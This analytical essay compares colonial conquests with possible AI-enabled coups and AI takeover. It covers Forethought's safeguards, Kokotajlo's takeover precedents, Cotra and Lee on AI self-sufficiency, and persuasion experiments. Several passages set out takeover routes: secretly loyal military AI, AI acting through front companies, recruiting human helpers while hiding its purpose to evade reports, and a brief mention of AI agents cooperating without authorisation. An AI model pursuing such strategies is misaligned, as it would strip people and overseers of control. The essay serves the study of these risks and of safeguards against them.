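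A conqueror also needs interpreters and informants. AI can already translate between major languages well enough for many purposes, so an invader today would depend less on an interpreter like Malintzin. But she also knew how Aztec nobles spoke to one another and what they took seriously. AI could learn some of this from recordings and documents. It would know less about people who kept their plans off phones and computers, so a ruler would still need someone willing to inform on them.

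### Lending and legitimacy

The Jagat Seths and other bankers provided coins that the Company did not have. AI can assess a loan or move a payment, but it can't lend a ruler resources that belong to someone else. If his AI systems and robots produced enough, he might not need to borrow, but he would probably need lenders before he reached that point. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds the factories for its robot army only after raising trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. The investors and customers would not have to know about the coup, so they could help it without having the chance to refuse.

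Legitimacy is harder to automate, because it consists of other people accepting that someone has the right to rule. The Company sought the right to collect Bengal's taxes from the Mughal emperor even after beating him in battle, partly because people who accept a ruler need less policing. AI could write propaganda and make a ruler seem more popular than he is, but it could also reduce his need for popularity. Davidson told AXRP that military rulers in Ghana gave up power after widespread discontent because the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace some of the people who refuse to cooperate in such cases.

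### When refusals stop an order

Suppose a ruler needs 20 units to carry out an order, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If automation cuts the number of units to five, the chance rises to about 77 per cent, although each unit is as likely to refuse as before.

These results depend on needing every unit and on each deciding separately. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

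| Situation, with a 5% chance that any one unit refuses | Chance that the ruler succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20 independent units, all needed | 36% |
| 5 independent units, all needed | 77% |
| 20 independent units, any 18 enough | 92% |
| 20 independent units, any 15 enough | Over 99.9% |
| 20 units that always make the same decision | 95% |

A ruler can often continue a conquest when a few units refuse orders, because he can send others or recruit replacements, as the British did in 1857 after losing most of the Bengal Army.

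Soldiers also watch one another before they pick a side. Davidson described to AXRP the theory of Naunihal Singh, author of *Seizing Power*, a book on military coups. Singh thinks soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting their own side and to end up with the winners. The plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army has already joined them. If no one contradicts the announcement, units that dislike the coup go along with it because they think the others support it. The same process can work against a ruler, since one public refusal may show other soldiers that they are not alone in objecting.

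Twenty robot units running copies of the same AI would probably behave much more alike than twenty human battalions. Nearly all of them would obey if the AI were loyal to the ruler, and nearly all would refuse illegal orders if its developers had trained it well to do so. Whether the orders were carried out would then depend more on who trained the AI than on how many units there were.

Buying AI from several independent developers would make such failures less likely to affect the whole army. But some human or AI forces would still have to be ready to oppose a coup, not just refuse to join it. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter could win with the secret loyalty of a tenth of an army's AI systems if the other 90 per cent did nothing.

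### Engineers, chip makers and rivals

A robot army needs chips, electricity, spare parts, software and mechanics, so a ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would still depend on the people who build and maintain them. These suppliers have less power to stop a coup than soldiers do, because a chip maker who objects can refuse the next order but usually can't switch off chips already in use. A coup may be over in days, but suppliers could cause more trouble for a ruler who had to keep his machines running for years.

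The V2U also shows how hard it can be to withhold parts. It contains a computer from the American company Nvidia, although US export controls forbid such sales to Russia. A supplier of a continuous service has more influence. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that many Ukrainian drones in one recent operation relied on Starshield, a satellite network run by the American company SpaceX. SpaceX could cut off a customer at once, much as colonial governments could cut off their soldiers' ammunition.

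A ruler would need far fewer engineers than soldiers, and he could pay the engineers very well. But engineers are harder to replace, so a refusal by a small team might hurt him more than a refusal by a battalion. Forethought expects AI and robots to take over the engineers' work too. If they did, he would depend on people even less, but he would still need human engineers in the years before that.

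Another reply is that a ruler's opponents will also have AI. In Ukraine, both sides keep copying each other's drones, and neither has gained a decisive advantage from them. Indian rulers likewise adopted European drill within a few decades, which made the Company's victories much harder to win. AI may therefore leave the balance of power between rival states roughly unchanged.

The opponents of a coup inside one country would be judges, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens. They might have only the public versions of AI, while the plotters had something much better. Forethought therefore wants developers to share AI that is good at strategy and persuasion as widely as possible. It would restrict access to military and hacking tools, but never so tightly that only one person or group could use them.

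### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders. An AI system does not fear execution or the loss of a pension, so in principle it could refuse more reliably than a soldier. If this worked, automation would make coups harder.

Forethought suggests several safeguards besides training AI to follow the law:

- Human officers would each command a small group of robots, or several officials would have to approve any order to a large one.
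- Armies would buy AI from several independent developers and fit weapons with an off-switch that does not rely on the AI itself.
- Outside auditors would look for secret loyalties, with access to the model's inner workings and its training data.
- Autonomous weapons might never fire on citizens at home, which would leave domestic uprisings to human soldiers.

The last proposal, which Forethought calls speculative, would preserve the kind of human refusal that has limited rulers. It would work only if an army still had enough human soldiers to do the job.

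The law can be unclear in a constitutional crisis. A president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally, and an AI trained to refuse illegal orders would have to decide which to believe. If developers trained it to defer to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. Commanders may also dislike weapons that question orders. According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Armies that remove the operators without training the AI to refuse illegal orders would lose that protection.

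A leader might remove the safeguards before trying to seize power. Forethought replies that he could not easily remove them alone if they were part of contracts or if other powerful people benefited from them. It also thinks many leaders would attempt a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some attempts. A law requiring human approval would not help much if the leader appointed everyone whose approval was needed.

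## Whether an AI system seizing power would need human helpers

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for their own goals instead of a human ruler's. Some skeptics argue that an AI system would first have to become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a much smaller advantage might be enough, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020).

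### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Besides Cortés, Kokotajlo discusses Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 Spaniards, captured its emperor in an ambush, and later took the capital with the help of Inca generals. Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from opponents who had more cannon than he did. All three men relied on local allies and also had to deal with European rivals.

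Better weapons explain part of the conquerors' success, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico. He thinks the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had more experience of conquest. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had already spent generations seizing ports along the African coast. The conquerors could judge which groups would join them and which promises they could break.

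An AI system with a similar lead in planning and persuasion would not need miraculous weapons. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

He doesn't explain how advisers would become rulers, but it might happen much as it did in Awadh, whose nawab came to depend on the Company troops he paid for. A government that let AI run its defences might also become unable to do without it, even if nobody decided to hand over power.

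### Disease, disorder and the choice of cases

Critics, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease had defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He also thought that the Spaniards would still have been hugely outnumbered even if disease had cut their opponents' strength by nine tenths. But a society that loses nine tenths of its people may keep much less than a tenth of its strength, because it can't quickly replace its commanders, officials and farmers. Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion, but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

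He was probably right about Mexico. Tlaxcala joined Cortés months before smallpox arrived, and McCaa's estimate of the deaths is well below nine tenths of the population. Peru fits his argument less well, because an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and set off a war between his sons before Pizarro arrived.

Barnett also thought the caveat made the conclusion trivial, since almost any organised group might take over a country in collapse. Kokotajlo replied that ordinary civil wars and rebellions, which are common, create enough disorder. The conquests in India and Africa support his reply, because the defenders there were divided but had not collapsed.

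His choice of cases is a bigger problem. He argued that three such conquests within a few decades, all by men from one small part of Europe, could hardly be luck. Before he knew about Albuquerque, he had also predicted that he would find a third case. But he was looking for successes, and similar expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them are known to have reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto had Spanish weapons and experience of conquest from serving under Pizarro in Peru, but his expedition lost about half of its 600 or so men in North America between 1539 and 1543 and conquered nothing. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

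Kokotajlo may also overrate the conquerors' skill. The Spaniards' opponents in America had no iron weapons or horses, so the Spanish advantage in equipment was arguably more than modest. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans steered some of Cortés's decisions. Five hundred local warriors with Spanish equipment might have failed because their neighbours already distrusted them, whereas Cortés was an outsider with no part in the old quarrels. An AI system might also benefit from being an outsider, at least at first.

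### Three readings of the colonial record

Kokotajlo uses the conquests to argue that a takeover might be easier than people think, but the same history can support other conclusions. The most hopeful is that a conqueror needs so many helpers that people can stop him by refusing to help. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, takes a similar view of AI. His team concluded that an AI system could wipe out humanity only if it met four conditions. It would have to adopt that goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without people afterwards. Causing extinction requires more than seizing power does, so the last condition may not apply to a takeover. The hopeful conclusion assumes that people would know whom they were helping,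 and that enough of them would refuse at about the same time.

Europeans found local helpers easily. In 1857 the British lost most of the Bengal Army, and they replaced most of its infantry within a year. If an AI system could recruit as easily, its need for human helpers would do little to protect people. This assumes that the system would have something to offer, such as money or help against a rival, and that nobody could organise a general refusal to help.

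It is also possible that the colonial record doesn't apply to AI. Britain had a limited supply of British soldiers, but an AI system can run as many copies of itself as it has computers for, and machines might do the physical work. This assumes that there are enough capable machines, and that people don't stop the AI before it controls those machines. In 2026, AI agents acted together without authorisation, which shows that AI systems can cooperate but not that they could run a factory.

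By copying itself, an AI system would gain some kinds of helper much sooner than others. Today it could have plenty of planners, clerks and translators, but hardly any helpers for physical work such as loading trucks. That would leave it in much the same position as the East India Company's few European officers without their sepoys.

### What AI needs from people today

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself after every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to keep the power on, repair their buildings and machines, and replace their chips. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres and power stations. No AI system can do all this now.

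The last column of the table gives rough guesses at how soon an AI system would suffer if people stopped helping.

| What an AI system needs | Who provides it now | When a refusal would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power station and grid workers, fuel suppliers | Within hours or days, once backup supplies ran out |
| Repairs | Data-centre technicians, makers of spare parts | Within weeks or months |
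| New chips | Miners, chemical firms, chip factories and the firms that equip them | Within years, because existing chips would go on working |
| Other physical labour | Builders, drivers, warehouse workers | Depends on what it was trying to do |
| Legal standing | People and companies that sign contracts and hold bank accounts | At once, if it needed to buy or rent something |

Legal standing is probably the easiest of these to get. The law generally doesn't let an AI system own property or open a bank account, but the system could act through a company whose owner or staff cooperated, perhaps without knowing the system's purpose. An AI system that had already seized power could change the law.

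An AI system seizing power would not have to recruit most of the other people it depended on. Power station workers, for example, keep data centres running by doing their ordinary jobs, and they would carry on unless somebody told them to stop. To use this dependence against the system, a government or company would have to discover the danger in time and know which computers to cut off.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon robots could take over the physical work. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the chance of that happening within 20 years is below 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it may never happen.

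Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is their control software. Lee thinks the robots also break down too often and that their hands are too clumsy. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, they would have built ten million in about ten years and a hundred million in a little over thirteen. But if each robot lasted only a week, even an output of ten million a year would keep fewer than 200,000 working at any one time.

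Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people to do what remains. These people would be spread around the world; a mine in Chile, for example, would need workers there. Skilled workers also know much that nobody has written down. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, other people might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do this work because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. The argument from profit is convincing for chip factories but weaker for the thousands of small suppliers they depend on.

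How many people AI needs matters as much as when it will need none. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She points out that if that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few willing defectors or people acting under threat might be enough. Lee thinks AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he expects it would still need tens of millions of these workers. Such a workforce would somewhat resemble a colonial army, with AI in place of the officers.

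Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, writes that "true takeover requires human redundancy". He therefore treats progress towards self-sufficient AI as a measure of how much bargaining power people are losing. Cotra thinks AI systems might instead hold power securely while people still did essential physical work. Colonial history supports her view, because Britain ruled India for ninety years after the rebellion of 1857 and needed Indian soldiers throughout. Indians could bargain over their terms of service without being in charge.

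### Whether AI could win people over

An AI system that wanted active helpers would have to persuade, pay or threaten them. The best evidence is about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which it was. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with AI about something non-political.

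| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation each, and could win £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The last row comes from a separate calculation, in which the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

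The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims shifted opinion more, and the accuracy of the claims made little difference.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

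Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Joining a seizure of power is very different from changing a rating or giving away part of a pound. A recruit would risk prison, might have to betray colleagues, and would have to stay committed long after the conversation ended. The participants in these experiments had volunteered for paid research and were strangers to the people trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may not have the same persuasive advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts. In a coup, that person could be a friend or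 a commanding officer.

An AI system could partly make up for a low success rate in recruiting by approaching many people, since hundreds of millions talk to chatbots every week. Suppose it asked 100 million people for help and one in 100,000 agreed. It would have 1,000 recruits, but almost 100 million people would have refused. If only one in a million of them reported the approach convincingly, the authorities would receive about 100 credible warnings. The East India Company could recruit openly, but an AI system that needed secrecy would have to choose its targets carefully or hide the purpose of the work.

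People opposing an AI system's attempt to seize power would probably have persuasive AI too. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain found that developers could train small, widely available models to persuade as well as the largest ones. The study tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. Governments and private citizens could therefore use persuasive AI to warn people against helping the AI system.

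Colonial recruiters relied on pay more than on persuasion, and an AI system with money might do the same. A contractor who installs equipment in a warehouse doesn't have to believe in the customer's aims, or even know what they are. Experiments on political opinions can't show how many people would take such work, or how many would quit once they became suspicious.

### Whether people would help a conqueror that was not human

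Colonial recruits often had no shared identity that set them against the conqueror. Humans facing AI might feel more united, because the difference between a person and a machine is so obvious. But the Spaniards were also far stranger to the Tlaxcalans than the Aztecs were, and Tlaxcala still judged them by their usefulness against its enemies. Modern states also have enemies, and a government that feared defeat might accept an AI system's help and put off worrying about the system's aims.

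A shared identity might also come too late, as nationalism did in India. And it can't influence people who don't realise they are helping AI against other humans. A sepoy could see that his officers were British, but someone working for an AI system might think he was serving a company, a general or his own government.

Colonial recruits also usually expected to survive the conqueror's victory and benefit from it, which was reasonable because the conqueror would still want soldiers and taxpayers. An AI system's promises would be harder to believe, because once it had enough robots it might not need its helpers. It would then have little reason to keep its word unless it valued doing so or wanted others to trust it. People who understood this would have a strong reason to refuse to help from the start.

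An AI system that had gained control could treat its human helpers well for a long time, and they would still have no guarantee that this would last. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, such a system would be in no hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

However, Cotra notes that a takeover would not necessarily involve human extinction. Someone who expected the AI to spare people, or to win with or without their help, might decide that helping it was the safest choice. The Tlaxcalans misjudged Cortés even though they had seen earlier conquests in central Mexico. People deciding whether to help an AI would have no earlier AI conquest to learn from, and some would probably misjudge it too.
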